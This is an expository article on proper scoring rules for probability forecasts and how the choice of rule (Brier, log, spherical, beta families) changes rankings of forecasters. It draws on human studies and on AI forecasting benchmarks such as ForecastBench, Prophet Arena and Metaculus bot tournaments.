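C's apparent lead over B can stop being statistically significant once the test accounts for correlation between questions. Suppose the eight "no" questions asked whether eight countries would ratify a treaty, and none did because the negotiations collapsed. The test should then swap the labels B and C on all eight questions together, which raises the p-value for the null that B dominates C from 0.004 to 0.5. The bootstrap should also keep related questions together. With five groups, the smallest p-value that sign randomization can produce is 1/32, or about 3%, however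 many questions each group contains.

Sequential tests have a similar weakness when questions are open at the same time. If one question resolves and its outcome makes the event in another more likely, the forecasts already made on the second question are out of date, and the bet is no longer fair to the two forecasters.

Forecasters who answer only easy questions get better scores, so two forecasters should be compared only on questions they both answered. But this doesn't help if someone skips questions selectively. If A had skipped the one event that A failed to predict, A would dominate C on the nine questions they had in common.

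Tournament organisers can prevent this by requiring an answer to every question, or by announcing in advance which forecast they will substitute for a missing one. Otherwise, an analyst can calculate bounds on the missing loss. The event that A skipped in this example happened, so any forecast on it would have added between 0 and 0.1(1 − θ) to A's average loss over the ten questions. At the upper limit, A's curve crosses C's again, so the data no longer show that A dominates.

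The forecasts being compared should also be made at the same time, since a later forecaster has seen more news. Matching them can mean discarding most of the data. *Forecasting for monetary policy* compared the Bank's forecasts with a Treasury survey whose forecasts referred to the end of the year. Aligning the horizons left one survey forecast per year, or 20 in total.

### What to report

If two curves cross, anyone who has seen them can pick a proper rule that puts their favourite first. For example, supporters of A could publish the Brier score, and supporters of B could publish the log score. Testing several rules and reporting only the most favourable one also raises the chance of a false positive above 5%.

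A report that claims one forecaster is better under every rule, or that the order depends on the rule, should therefore include:

- every forecast and outcome, question by question, with dates and any groups of related questions, so that others can apply their own rule;
- the set of questions that all the forecasters answered, with the number each one skipped and how the analyst dealt with them;
- the curve of differences between forecasters, with a simultaneous band that takes the groups into account;
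- the thresholds where the order reverses;
- the rule behind any single headline number, and evidence that somebody named it before the scores were known.

A single summary score is still useful when people have to choose a forecaster and the curves don't show which is better. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017) acknowledges that the diagrams can be inconclusive. Ehm and colleagues say that organisers who reward forecasters should disclose the scoring function, and they cite the competition platform Kaggle, which routinely tells participants before a contest starts.

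## How much rankings have changed in practice

The Murphy curves of two forecasters often cross, but the usual scoring rules could still give most forecasters similar ranks. The first researchers to study this thought they did. Staël von Holstein wrote in 1970 that, at least for average scores, "different scoring rules lead to essentially the same rankings of the assessors". In 1971, Winkler reported that the Brier, log and spherical scores gave similar rankings of people who forecast American football games.

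### High correlations and large moves

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, reanalyzed data from early forecasting experiments. He compared rankings using the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In one of Staël von Holstein's experiments, 72 people gave probabilities for five ranges of a stock's price. The correlation between the Brier (quadratic) and log rankings was between 0.77 and 0.94 in single sessions, and 0.86 for scores averaged over ten sessions. In another experiment, 30 people forecast the weather, and the correlation was 0.88. But some people's ranks changed by as much as 50% when the log score replaced the quadratic or spherical score.

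Such moves can occur even when two rankings are highly correlated. If the rankings of N people under two rules have a rank correlation of ρ, the average squared change in rank is (1 − ρ)(N² − 1)/6. For 72 people and a correlation of 0.86, the root-mean-square change is about 11 places.

Bickel also had exam results from five years of a decision analysis course at Stanford, covering 1,030 students. The exam had 15 multiple-choice questions, and students gave a probability to each of four possible answers. The correlation between the Brier and log rankings of total scores was 0.991. Even with a correlation that high, a student in a class of 200 would typically move about 8 places. These students knew that the log score would determine their marks, which gave them a strong reason not to put 0% on any answer. People who expect a different rule may be less careful, and then the log score can rank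 them very differently.

On a single yes/no question, every strictly proper rule ranks people in the same order, because a higher probability for what happened always scores better. Rules can disagree about yes/no forecasts only when scores are combined across several questions. With more than two possible answers, they can disagree on a single question. Suppose one student puts 50% on the right answer and 50% on one wrong answer, while another puts 48% on the right answer and 26% on each of two wrong answers. The log score depends only on the probability of the right answer, so it favours the first student. The Brier score also penalizes putting 50% on a single wrong answer, so it favours the second. Bickel points out that students are likely to find this unfair.

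Machete (2011) criticizes Bickel for finding different rankings without seeing why they differed. That is a bit harsh, since this example is Bickel's explanation for questions with more than two possible answers. But for yes/no questions, the explanation has to come from how the rules treat overconfidence and underconfidence, which Machete worked out.

### Ten forecasters on 21 questions

Merkle and Steyvers found much larger changes on yes/no questions, where the popular rules were supposed to agree best. Their data came from a website that asked the general public about world events. The site had over 1,000 forecasters and over 200 questions, but people chose which questions to answer, so the study ended up with just ten forecasters who had all answered the same 21.

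The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was 0.15. The forecaster who came third on Brier came last on log, and the winner on log came fourth on Brier. Merkle and Steyvers also tried a rule from the beta family with α = 9 and β = 3, which puts most of its weight on thresholds around 75%. Its ranking correlated 0.81 with Brier and 0.31 with log, and its winner came sixth on Brier.

They couldn't share the real forecasts, so they published artificial ones with similar properties. Ehm and colleagues later used these for their Murphy diagrams. The artificial data give the same Brier and log rankings as the real data, so we can use them to see where the low correlation comes from.

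Most of the change in rankings comes from forecasts of 0% and 100%. Five of the ten artificial forecasters, including the top three by Brier score, gave 0% to something that happened or 100% to something that didn't. Their log scores would be infinite, so Merkle and Steyvers counted 0% as 0.01% and 100% as 99.99%. The choice of cutoff makes a big difference, as the next table shows for the artificial data. Any forecast closer to 0% or 100% than the cutoff is moved to the cutoff.

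| Lowest forecast allowed | Rank correlation, Brier and log | Log rank of the forecaster who is third on Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.15 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.59 | 6 |
| 1% | 0.83 | 5 |

So the figure of 0.15 reflects how 0% forecasts are treated as much as it does the difference between squared and logarithmic penalties. A cutoff of 1% limits the log penalty to 4.6, and the two rules then agree fairly well. But that cutoff is too high if people act on risks of one in a thousand, because raising every 0% forecast to 1% hides the mistakes that matter to them.

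The result under the third rule is also odd. In the artificial data, the winner's forecasts all fall between 18% and 64%, so someone who follows them with a threshold of 75% never acts and misses the three events that happened. At that threshold, one needless action counts as much as three missed events, and several rivals gave 100% to an event that didn't happen. The forecaster won mostly by never being confident enough to cause a needless action, and someone who said 50% every time would also have avoided needless actions at that threshold.

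Merkle and Steyvers acknowledge that ten forecasters are very few. They add that correlations might vary less in a larger group, although a larger group also gives each forecaster more ranks to move through.

### Does the crowd beat the individual?

In a different comparison with a larger sample, Merkle and Steyvers took the 624 people who had answered at least eight questions and compared each person with the average forecast on the questions that person had chosen. Under the Brier score, the average beat 519 of them (83%), which is the "wisdom of crowds" effect. It also beat just over 80% under the log score and other symmetric rules from the beta family. Under the rule with α = 0.4 and β = 3.45, it beat only 333 (53%).

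That rule has an average threshold of about 10%, so it mostly reflects users who act on small risks. A "yes" in these data meant a change from the status quo, such as a new conflict or a leader losing power. Merkle and Steyvers think the average forecast was good at predicting no change but did badly on some of the changes, which individuals had predicted more often.

The shape of the penalties probably matters too. If two people forecast 0% and 100% for an event that doesn't happen, their Brier penalties are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, but their average forecast of 50% has a penalty of only 0.25. Under the Brier and log scores, the average forecast on a question never has a worse penalty than the individuals have on average, whatever happens. The rule with β = 3.45 doesn't guarantee this. When an event doesn't happen, it gives a 50% forecast about 85% of the penalty for a 100% forecast,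 so the average of 0% and 100% does worse than the two people do on average.

The 53% figure has several limitations. Merkle and Steyvers searched many rules and reported one that made the effect disappear, but they don't argue that it is a sensible rule. It is also "practically non-strict", since it barely separates forecasts from about 70% to 100%, and they say the effect might be more robust if such rules were excluded. Their 95% interval of 49% to 57% assumes that the 624 comparisons are independent, although many people answered the same questions. Counting the people beaten also leaves out the margin of each win or loss.

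### When the cost ratio is fixed

Merkle and Steyvers found that most of the variation in their results came from changing the relative cost of a false alarm, α/(α + β). When they varied α and β but held this ratio fixed, the ranking of the ten forecasters stayed much the same, and so did the share of individuals whom the average beat. They suggest that the exact rule may not matter much if the ratio is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, conclusions can still vary a lot between rules with the same ratio.

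This finding doesn't cover the log score, so it doesn't imply that Brier and log should agree, even though both treat false alarms and missed events symmetrically. The lowest value of α in their comparison was 0.5, while the log score has α = β = 0, which leaves the ratio undefined. Their own correlation of 0.15 is also a good reason not to extend the finding to the log score.

Merkle and Steyvers repeated the exercise with two other families of rules. In one, which includes the spherical score, rankings also varied less once they had fixed the parameter that plays the role of the cost ratio, and stayed closer to the Brier ranking overall. In the other, which includes the Brier score, the remaining parameter mattered more. When it is large, only the most extreme forecasts affect the score. Fixing one parameter therefore doesn't always make rankings stable. They warn that their strategy is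 "not foolproof", even with a cost ratio near 0.5.

### One AI model trained under five rules

Proper scoring rules are also used in AI as rewards during training. Training under a different rule can change the forecasts themselves, which is easy to confuse with the change in ranking that comes from evaluating existing forecasts under a different rule.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, report enough results to tell them apart. Three of the five researchers work at Lightning Rod Labs, a company that sells forecasting tools. They trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on 7,076 yes/no questions about news events. For each question the model wrote eight answers, each ending in a probability, and training made an answer more likely if it scored better than the group's average. They ran this training separately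 with the Brier, log and spherical scores and two beta rules. Beta(2,8) has an average threshold of 20%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates on thresholds near 50%.

They tested the five trained variants and the untrained model on 965 other questions, with five answers per question. Comparing the columns within each row of the next table isolates the effect of evaluation. The figures are penalties, so lower is better.

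| Trained under | Brier | Log | Spherical | Beta(2,8) | Beta(8,8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.1823 | 0.0996 | 0.1078 |
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.1835 | 0.0993 | 0.1093 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.1859 | 0.1003 | 0.1107 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.1856 | 0.1017 | 0.1094 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.1902 | 0.1093 | 0.1113 |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.2097 | 0.1067 | 0.1297 |

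The Brier and log scores rank the six in the same order except for the top two, which are 0.0005 apart on Brier. By comparison, the Brier-trained variant beat the untrained model by 0.021, with a 95% interval from 0.012 to 0.031.

The swap at the top also depended on how the researchers combined the five answers. When they took the median, the Brier-trained variant won under all five rules, and Brier and log gave identical rankings. When they used a single answer per question, the variant trained on Beta(2,8) came first under both Brier and log. So the number of answers changed the top of the ranking at least as much as the choice between Brier and log did.

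The variant trained on Beta(8,8) beats the untrained model on the Brier score but loses to it under Beta(2,8). This reversal is more stable, since it happens with all three ways of using the answers. Rewards that concentrate on thresholds near 50% do little to train a model to distinguish a 5% risk from a 15% one, so it makes sense that users with low thresholds didn't benefit. The researchers didn't test whether the difference under Beta(2,8) is significant.

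The table might also suggest that training on a rule is the best way to do well under it. That holds for Brier and log, but the Beta(8,8) variant comes fifth under Beta(8,8), and each variant is the result of a single training run. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier training with three random seeds. Averaged over the three runs, the log-trained model was slightly better on both scores:

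| Trained under | Mean Brier | Range, Brier | Mean log | Range, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1651 | 0.1638 to 0.1670 | 0.5126 | 0.5096 to 0.5184 |
| Brier | 0.1662 | 0.1635 to 0.1682 | 0.5242 | 0.5195 to 0.5268 |

The original result, in which each model scored better under the rule it was trained on, therefore no longer holds. The two ranges overlap almost completely on the Brier score. All three log-trained runs beat all three Brier-trained runs on the log score, which suggests an effect of training, though three runs of each is a small sample.

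The choice of evaluation rule still matters when picking a single run, even though the two training methods are nearly tied on Brier score. Of the six runs, the one with the best Brier score was Brier-trained, and it ranks fourth on log score.

One model made all these forecasts from the same news summaries, so they probably resemble each other more than forecasts from ten independent forecasters would. Turtel and colleagues also limited forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which caps the log penalty at 6.9. Both the similarity and the limit should make the scoring rules' rankings agree more.

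### A comparison of twelve forecasting systems

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with search tools on 230 events between March and May 2026, many with more than two possible outcomes. The twelve forecasters include several trained or prompted versions of GLM-4.5-Air, other companies' models, and a reference forecast that gives every outcome the same probability.

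They report the Brier score and how far each forecaster's log score falls short of the crowd's. The second measure ranks forecasters exactly as the log score would, because the crowd's log score is the same for everybody.

| Forecaster | Brier | Log shortfall | Brier rank | Log rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.624 | 0.364 | 1 | 1 |
| ALPHABET without memory | 0.626 | 0.399 | 2 | 2 |
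| ALPHABET with memory | 0.630 | 0.413 | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.653 | 0.482 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 0.656 | 0.468 | 5 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.663 | 0.530 | 6 | 8 |
| ALPHABET, single date | 0.668 | 0.507 | 7 | 7 |
| GLM-4.5-Air with BLF | 0.671 | 0.458 | 8 | 4 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.719 | 0.738 | 9 | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.731 | 0.726 | 10 | 9 |
| OpenForecaster | 0.765 | 0.845 | 11 | 12 |
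| Equal probabilities | 0.771 | 0.727 | 12 | 10 |

The rank correlation between the Brier and log scores is 0.88, and the top three systems are the same. In the middle of the ranking, GLM-4.5-Air with the BLF forecasting method moves up four places under the log score. Near the bottom, MiniMax-M2.5 and OpenForecaster beat the uninformed reference forecast on the Brier score but lose to it on the log score. However, the confidence intervals are wide enough that MiniMax's log-score deficit of 0.011 could easily be due to chance.

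### ForecastBench

Most people who follow AI forecasting see a leaderboard rather than a table comparing rankings under two scoring rules. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one such leaderboard, ForecastBench, which tests language models on two kinds of questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and dataset questions come from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts.

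The leaderboard started with plain Brier scores. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* explains that this stopped working once forecasters answered different sets of questions, so the leaderboard now adjusts the Brier score for the difficulty of each question. *The copier line*, a forum post that works through the leaderboard's code, reports that the difficulty of a market question is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. The leaderboard subtracts this from the forecaster's own squared error, averages the results and adds a constant.

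The leaderboard then converts the score to a "Brier Index" by taking the square root, subtracting it from 1 and multiplying by 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and someone who always says 50% gets 50 before any adjustment. With the constant in the post, copying the market price on the due date would score about 72. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the results, shows an overall score and separate scores for market and dataset questions. The overall score is the plain average of the market and dataset scores, however many questions of each kind a forecaster answered.

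The Forecasting Research Institute notes in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that the new index leaves the ranking unchanged, because a lower Brier score always gives a higher index. But the change of scale alone moved the institute's estimate of when the best language models will match superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, from March 2027 to May 2027. The institute estimates this date by fitting a straight line to the best models' scores, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on the other. The shift is small compared with the 95% intervals, which are about two years wide for both estimates.

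The square root also rewards people for rounding to 0 or 100% when the index covers a single question, because the unadjusted index is then 100 minus the absolute error in percentage points. Over many questions this incentive nearly disappears, because one forecast hardly changes the average inside the square root.

The forecasts for each question are public, so anybody can score them under another rule. *The copier line* counts 2,065 files from 33 rounds. Within a round, the models mostly face the same questions, which makes the comparison fair. Nobody seems to have published the whole leaderboard re-ranked under the log score or any other proper rule. A proper re-ranking would also require measuring difficulty again, because the current adjustment is in Brier units and a forecast that beats the market by squared error can lose to it by log score.

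*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026), an unreviewed preprint from a group that builds forecasting systems, re-ranks the models on market questions by how much their Brier score beats the market's. As with the crowd's log score, the market's score is the same for every model, so subtracting it can't change the order. The new ranking therefore matched the Brier ranking exactly in all 25 rounds, which isn't evidence that the ranking would stay the same under a different scoring rule.

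In the preprint, Vaticinus Research split each round's questions into random halves and ranked the models by Brier score on each half. The reliability of the rankings was 0.87. Some disagreement is therefore normal even under one rule, because different questions favour different models. If Brier and log rankings of the same forecasts had a correlation of about 0.9, the choice of rule would matter roughly as much as the random selection of questions. Vaticinus Research also ranked models by how much information they add to the market price, but the reliability of that ranking was only 0.09.

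The comparison between AI and people has a different weakness, which is that the two sides answered different questions. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the superforecasters answered one fixed set in mid-2024, while newer AI systems answer others, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. The piece is by Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, which has an interest in the result, but the point is correct. Re-scoring the files under more rules wouldn't settle whether one side dominates the other, because both sides would have to answer the same questions.

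### Prophet Arena and betting returns

Prophet Arena takes its questions from Kalshi, a US prediction market. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, describe the benchmark and the results for 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, three quarters of them about sports. It gives all models the same news and market data. It reports the Brier score, a calibration error, and the return from betting on the model's forecasts. The paper highlights five of the 23 models:

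| Model | Brier | Calibration error | Return per $1 bet | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 | $0.943 | 1, 2, 1 |
| Grok-4 | 0.189 | 0.043 | $0.864 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 | $0.909 | 3, 1, 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 | $0.883 | 4, 5, 3 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 | $0.805 | 5, 4, 5 |

(The leaderboard updates continuously, so these models are no longer the current ones.)

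The rankings differ, and Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the measures capture different things. Calibration error isn't a proper score, so its disagreement with the Brier score is unsurprising. The betting return is more relevant here because it is a proper score, although it doesn't look like one.

The simulated bettor spends $1 on every market, buying "Yes" if the forecast is at or above the market price q and "No" otherwise. If the two prices add up to $1, a winning "Yes" pays 1/q and a winning "No" pays 1/(1 − q). A bettor who wrongly buys "Yes" therefore ends up with 1/(1 − q) less than somebody who knew the outcome, and one who wrongly buys "No" ends up with 1/q less. These differences are the elementary losses of a user with threshold q, multiplied by 1/(q(1 − q)).

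The betting return scores each forecast at one threshold, the market price, and gives that threshold the same weight as the log score does. A bet at a price of 2% has about 13 times the weight of one at 50%, so a few long shots can determine the ranking. This makes the confidence intervals wide. Claude Sonnet 4 returned 4.5 cents per dollar more than Grok-4, but the 95% intervals for their returns are ±10 and ±5 cents, respectively, so the reversal between the two could be luck. All five models lost money.

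In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues score the market price as if it were another forecaster, rather than subtracting a difficulty estimate from the Brier scores in this table. The market price gets 0.187, between GPT-5 and Grok-4. They drop forecasts from the last three hours before an event resolves, when access to breaking news matters more than reasoning. They have published a random sample of 100 events, which is enough to try out other rules but too few to establish small differences between models. The paper's main comparison includes only one strictly proper rule, so the betting return is the closest it comes to a published re-ranking.

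### Metaculus's AI tournaments

Metaculus compares teams of AI systems ("bots") with teams of professional forecasters ("Pros") on a shared set of questions. Its peer score is a hundred times the difference between log scores, so here the log score is the headline rule. Because both teams answer the same questions, the comparison doesn't need a separate adjustment for difficulty. *Spot* scores use the forecasts at one moment instead of averaging over a question's lifetime. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, gives the results for four quarters, where a negative score means that the bots did worse:

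| Quarter | Bot team's score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

A score of −20 means the Pros typically gave about 1.22 times as much probability to what happened as the bots did. A steady difference would also show up in the Brier score. But the same average could come from a few questions on which the bots were confident and wrong, as with forecaster A, who lost to B on the log score because of one miss but still beat B on the Brier score. We can't distinguish these cases from the four averages alone, so we don't know who would have won under the Brier score.

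## Choosing one rule or a narrower set of rules

ForecastBench ranks forecasters by the Brier score, and Metaculus ranks them by the log score. Both scores reward honest forecasts, so honesty alone is no reason to prefer one. When forecasters' Murphy curves cross, anyone who publishes a ranking is therefore also judging which errors matter most. Hu and Kash (2025), in *Choice of Scoring Rules for Indirect Elicitation of Properties with Parametric Assumptions*, point out that researchers have written a lot about which rules are proper but very little about how to choose among them. Most people pick the Brier, log or spherical score.

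### The case for the log score

The log score depends only on the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, a property called *locality*. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* credits Shuford, Albert and Massengill with proving that the log score and its rescaled versions are the only proper rules with this property. Their proof assumed that the penalty changes smoothly with the probability, but McCutcheon shows that this assumption is unnecessary.

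The Brier score isn't local when a question has more than two possible answers. Suppose that, on a question with three, one forecaster gives 10% to the right answer and 90% to a wrong one, while another gives 0% to the right answer and 50% to each wrong one. Their squared errors add up to 1.62 and 1.50, so the second forecaster gets the better (lower) score despite ruling out the right answer. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* calls rules that allow this "implausible". It proves that the quadratic and spherical scores can rank one forecast above another that gave the actual outcome a thousand times as much probability, or any other multiple.

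The probabilities of things that didn't happen can still affect how much a user loses, because people choose what to do by looking at the whole forecast. The 90% forecast could persuade someone to stake everything on a wrong answer, while the 50–50 forecast might lead them to hedge. Locality also can't settle which rule to use for yes/no questions, because the probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes", which makes the Brier and spherical scores local too.

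A second argument does apply to yes/no questions. To maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, a Kelly bettor stakes their entire fortune on every question, putting a fraction x on "yes" and the rest on "no", where x is their forecast. If a "yes" contract that pays $1 costs q, and a "no" contract costs 1 − q, the fortune is multiplied by x/q when the event happens and by (1 − x)/(1 − q) when it doesn't. The logarithm of that multiplier is the log score of the price minus the log score of the bettor, so a better log score means faster growth.

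Suppose A sets the prices on the ten questions and B bets against them. B's fortune is multiplied by 0.7/0.99 on each of the eight "no" questions, by 0.5/0.9 on the first "yes" question and by 0.5/0.01 on the second, so B ends with 1.74 times the starting amount. A loses money to B despite having the better Brier score. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* states the general result that a bookmaker with a worse log score than a gambler should expect to lose to that gambler, regardless of how the two score under other rules.

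The example also shows how much can depend on one question. If the event that A missed comes last, B has lost 97% of the fortune by then, and a single fifty-fold payout more than restores it. This fits a Kelly bettor reasonably well, since the bettor's gains and losses compound, but it poorly fits a city that decides each week whether to cancel a festival, because one bad decision doesn't shrink the stakes of all the later ones. *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* concedes that the betting interpretation assumes a specific scenario. It also offers a plainer interpretation, in which a lead of 1, using logarithms to base 2, means that a forecaster typically gave twice as much probability to what happened as the other forecaster did.

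Another of Bickel's arguments concerns forecasters who are paid according to their scores. Those who dislike risk may shade their forecasts to avoid a very bad payment, and in many situations they do this least under the log score. But Bickel found that the shading is fairly small, so it is a weak reason for choosing one rule over another.

### The case for the Brier score

In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) objected that the log score is too sensitive to small differences between small probabilities, so that a single confident but wrong forecast can decide a ranking. Machete replied that forecasters shouldn't give 0% to possible events. Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) to an event that has never happened in n attempts.

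Another response is to cap the penalty. According to Decision Science News, Winkler treated every probability below 0.1% as 0.1% in his 1971 study. The capped rule is still proper but no longer strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.1% and 0.001% get the same score. Neither response helps forecaster A, who lost to B because of a forecast of 1%.

Selten supports the Brier score with a proof that it is the only score, apart from changes of scale, with four desirable properties. The property that excludes the log and spherical scores is *neutrality*. Suppose one theory gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 30%, and one of them is correct. Neutrality requires the gap between the two theories' expected scores to be the same whichever theory is correct. Under the Brier score, the gap is 0.04 either way. Under the log score, it is 0.154 if the 10% theory is wrong but only 0.116 if the 30%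 theory is wrong, which gives the 30% theory an advantage before anybody has collected data.

If one theory gives a probability of 10% and the other gives 30%, the wrong one misleads users whose thresholds θ are between those values. Each of these users loses θ − 0.1 on average if the true probability is 10%, and 0.3 − θ if it is 30%. Neutrality requires the total loss, weighted by the scoring rule, to be the same in both cases, so the weighted average threshold in that range must be 20%. The weighted average must likewise be the midpoint for every other pair of probabilities, and only a flat weight meets this condition.

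So for yes/no events, neutrality is equivalent to weighting all thresholds evenly, as the Brier score does. Someone who doubts that this weighting suits their users has equally good reason to doubt neutrality.

### Choosing by the direction of error

Machete instead chooses a rule by asking which kind of error we would rather have. When two forecasts have errors of equal size, the log score favours the one nearer 50% and the spherical score favours the more confident one. Machete recommends the log score for forecasts of drought in the UK, because underestimating the risk could leave water companies unprepared. For forecasts of extreme inflation, it recommends the spherical score, because overestimating the risk could start a rush to buy before prices rise.

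The first recommendation works better than the second. For an event with a true probability of 5%, the expected costs of two wrong forecasts are:

| Forecast | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0009 | 0.0163 | 0.00049 |
| 8% | 0.0009 | 0.0070 | 0.00055 |

The log score penalizes the underestimate more than twice as heavily as the overestimate. The spherical score penalizes the overestimate more, but only by about 13%, so it gives little protection against exaggerated forecasts of inflation. A rule with extra weight on thresholds just above 5% would protect against them better.

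### Rules built for one user

If we know who will use the forecasts, we can build the rule from that person's utilities instead of relying on general arguments. Johnstone, Jose and Winkler (2011), in *Tailored scoring rules for probabilities*, do this for a decision maker who consults an expert. Their rules reward the expert for honesty and for being confident in the way that helps this decision maker. Under a standard rule, an expert might work hard to tell 40% from 60% when the decision maker only needs to tell 2% from 10%. When the utilities don't lead to a neat formula, Johnstone and colleagues calculate the scores numerically and suggest giving the expert a graph or table.

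Choosing a rule is harder when there is a second user. The city that cancels festivals when the chance of a storm is above 75% ranks A ahead of C, with average losses of 0.025 and 0.050. A user with a threshold of 25% ranks C ahead of A, with average losses of 0 and 0.075. If these are the only two users, we can add their losses, and C has the lower total unless the city has more than three times as much at stake as the other user. But a public leaderboard has thousands of readers with unknown thresholds and stakes. Any rule chosen for them, including the Brier or log score, is a guess about how to weight the thresholds.

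### Limiting the range of thresholds

It is often easier to say which thresholds are implausible than to weight the plausible ones. Medicine has a method based on this, *decision curve analysis*, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006. A doctor who orders a biopsy whenever the risk of cancer is above 10% is accepting nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found. The *net benefit* of a forecast at threshold θ uses that exchange rate:

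net benefit = share of patients treated correctly − share treated needlessly × θ/(1 − θ).

Analysts plot net benefit only for thresholds that doctors might reasonably use. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) shows that net benefit at threshold θ equals the base rate minus S/(1 − θ), where S is the average elementary score. Net benefit therefore ranks forecasters at any single threshold exactly as a Murphy diagram does.

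In 2017, Assel and colleagues used decision curve analysis to criticize the Brier score because it averages over all thresholds, including ones no clinician would consider. Flores and colleagues accept the criticism and propose Brier and log scores that average only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

The bounded Brier score takes little extra work to compute. An analyst raises every forecast below the range to its lower edge, lowers every forecast above the range to its upper edge, and calculates the Brier score as usual. The result is the bounded score, apart from a change of scale and an amount that depends only on the outcomes.

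For A and C, limiting the range does more than change an average. Suppose every user has a threshold of at least 20% and below 60%. Those who follow C then act on exactly the right questions and lose nothing, while those who follow A miss one event. C therefore beats A in the sample under every proper rule that puts some weight on this range and none outside it. We no longer have to choose between Brier, log and spherical weights. (A and B still trade places at 30% and 50%, so the range doesn't settle who comes second.)

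This result depends on the exact endpoints of the range. If the range starts at 15%, C still wins on the bounded Brier score but no longer under every rule, because A is better for users with thresholds between 15% and 20%. A is also better at exactly 60%. As with the choice of rule, analysts should choose the range before they see the curves and give a reason for it. Doctors can do this for a biopsy, but it is much harder for a website that forecasts world events.

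A bounded rule also isn't strictly proper. With a range of 20% to 60%, forecasts of 1% and 15% get the same score, so forecasters have no incentive to distinguish them. Organisers can avoid this problem by rewarding forecasters under a strictly proper rule and using the narrower range only to compare the results.

Many machine-learning researchers already use a much narrower range of thresholds, perhaps without realizing it, because they evaluate classifiers by accuracy. Accuracy is the share of cases on the correct side of 50%, so it reflects only that threshold. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024, and at two of the three, over half the papers used accuracy to evaluate classifiers. Accuracy is the right measure when a false alarm and a missed event are equally bad, which is rarely true in medicine or criminal justice. Merkle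 and Steyvers suggest fixing how bad one mistake is relative to the other, which is less drastic because it still spreads weight over a range of thresholds.

### Curves that cross once

We can also narrow the set of rules by restricting how the weight changes with the threshold. Delong and Wüthrich prove a result of this kind for calibrated forecasters whose curves cross exactly once. Consider an event that happens 30% of the time, and two calibrated forecasters:

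- G says 10% half the time and 50% half the time.
- H says 20% three quarters of the time and 60% one quarter of the time.

| Threshold θ | Expected loss, G | Expected loss, H |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.080 | 0.105 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.135 |
| 40% | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| 50% | 0.150 | 0.125 |

G is better at thresholds below 40%, and H is better between 40% and 60%. G's forecasts have the larger variance, 0.04 against 0.03, so G has the better Brier score, 0.17 against 0.18. The theorem then implies that G wins under every rule whose weight never rises as the threshold increases. This is because G's lead at low thresholds outweighs H's lead at high ones when all thresholds have equal weight, and moving weight from high thresholds to low ones can only help G. If the forecaster with the larger variance were better at high thresholds, that forecaster would win under every rule whose weight never falls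 as the threshold increases.

For yes/no events, the same reasoning works even if the forecasts aren't calibrated, provided we compare their Brier scores instead of their variances. If two forecasts' Murphy curves cross once, the forecast with the better Brier score also wins under every rule that, compared with the Brier score, shifts weight towards the end of the scale where that forecast does better.

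The result doesn't automatically cover the log score, because the log score's weight falls up to 50% and rises afterwards. G does beat H on the log score, 0.509 to 0.544, but we have to calculate that separately. If both forecasters' probabilities are always below 50%, as they often will be for rare events, the log score's weight falls over all the thresholds that matter, and the result applies. The result doesn't apply to A and C, because their curves cross three times. Delong and Wüthrich leave multiple crossings for future work.

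### Is there one correct measure of accuracy?

Philosophers have a version of this dispute that starts from accuracy rather than from users. They call a person's degree of belief in a claim a *credence*, and some hold that only accuracy makes credences good or bad. In 1998, James Joyce used this idea to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain is less accurate than someone who gives 50% to each, whether or not it rains. Under suitable measures of accuracy, for every set of credences that violates these laws, there is another set that is more accurate whatever happens.

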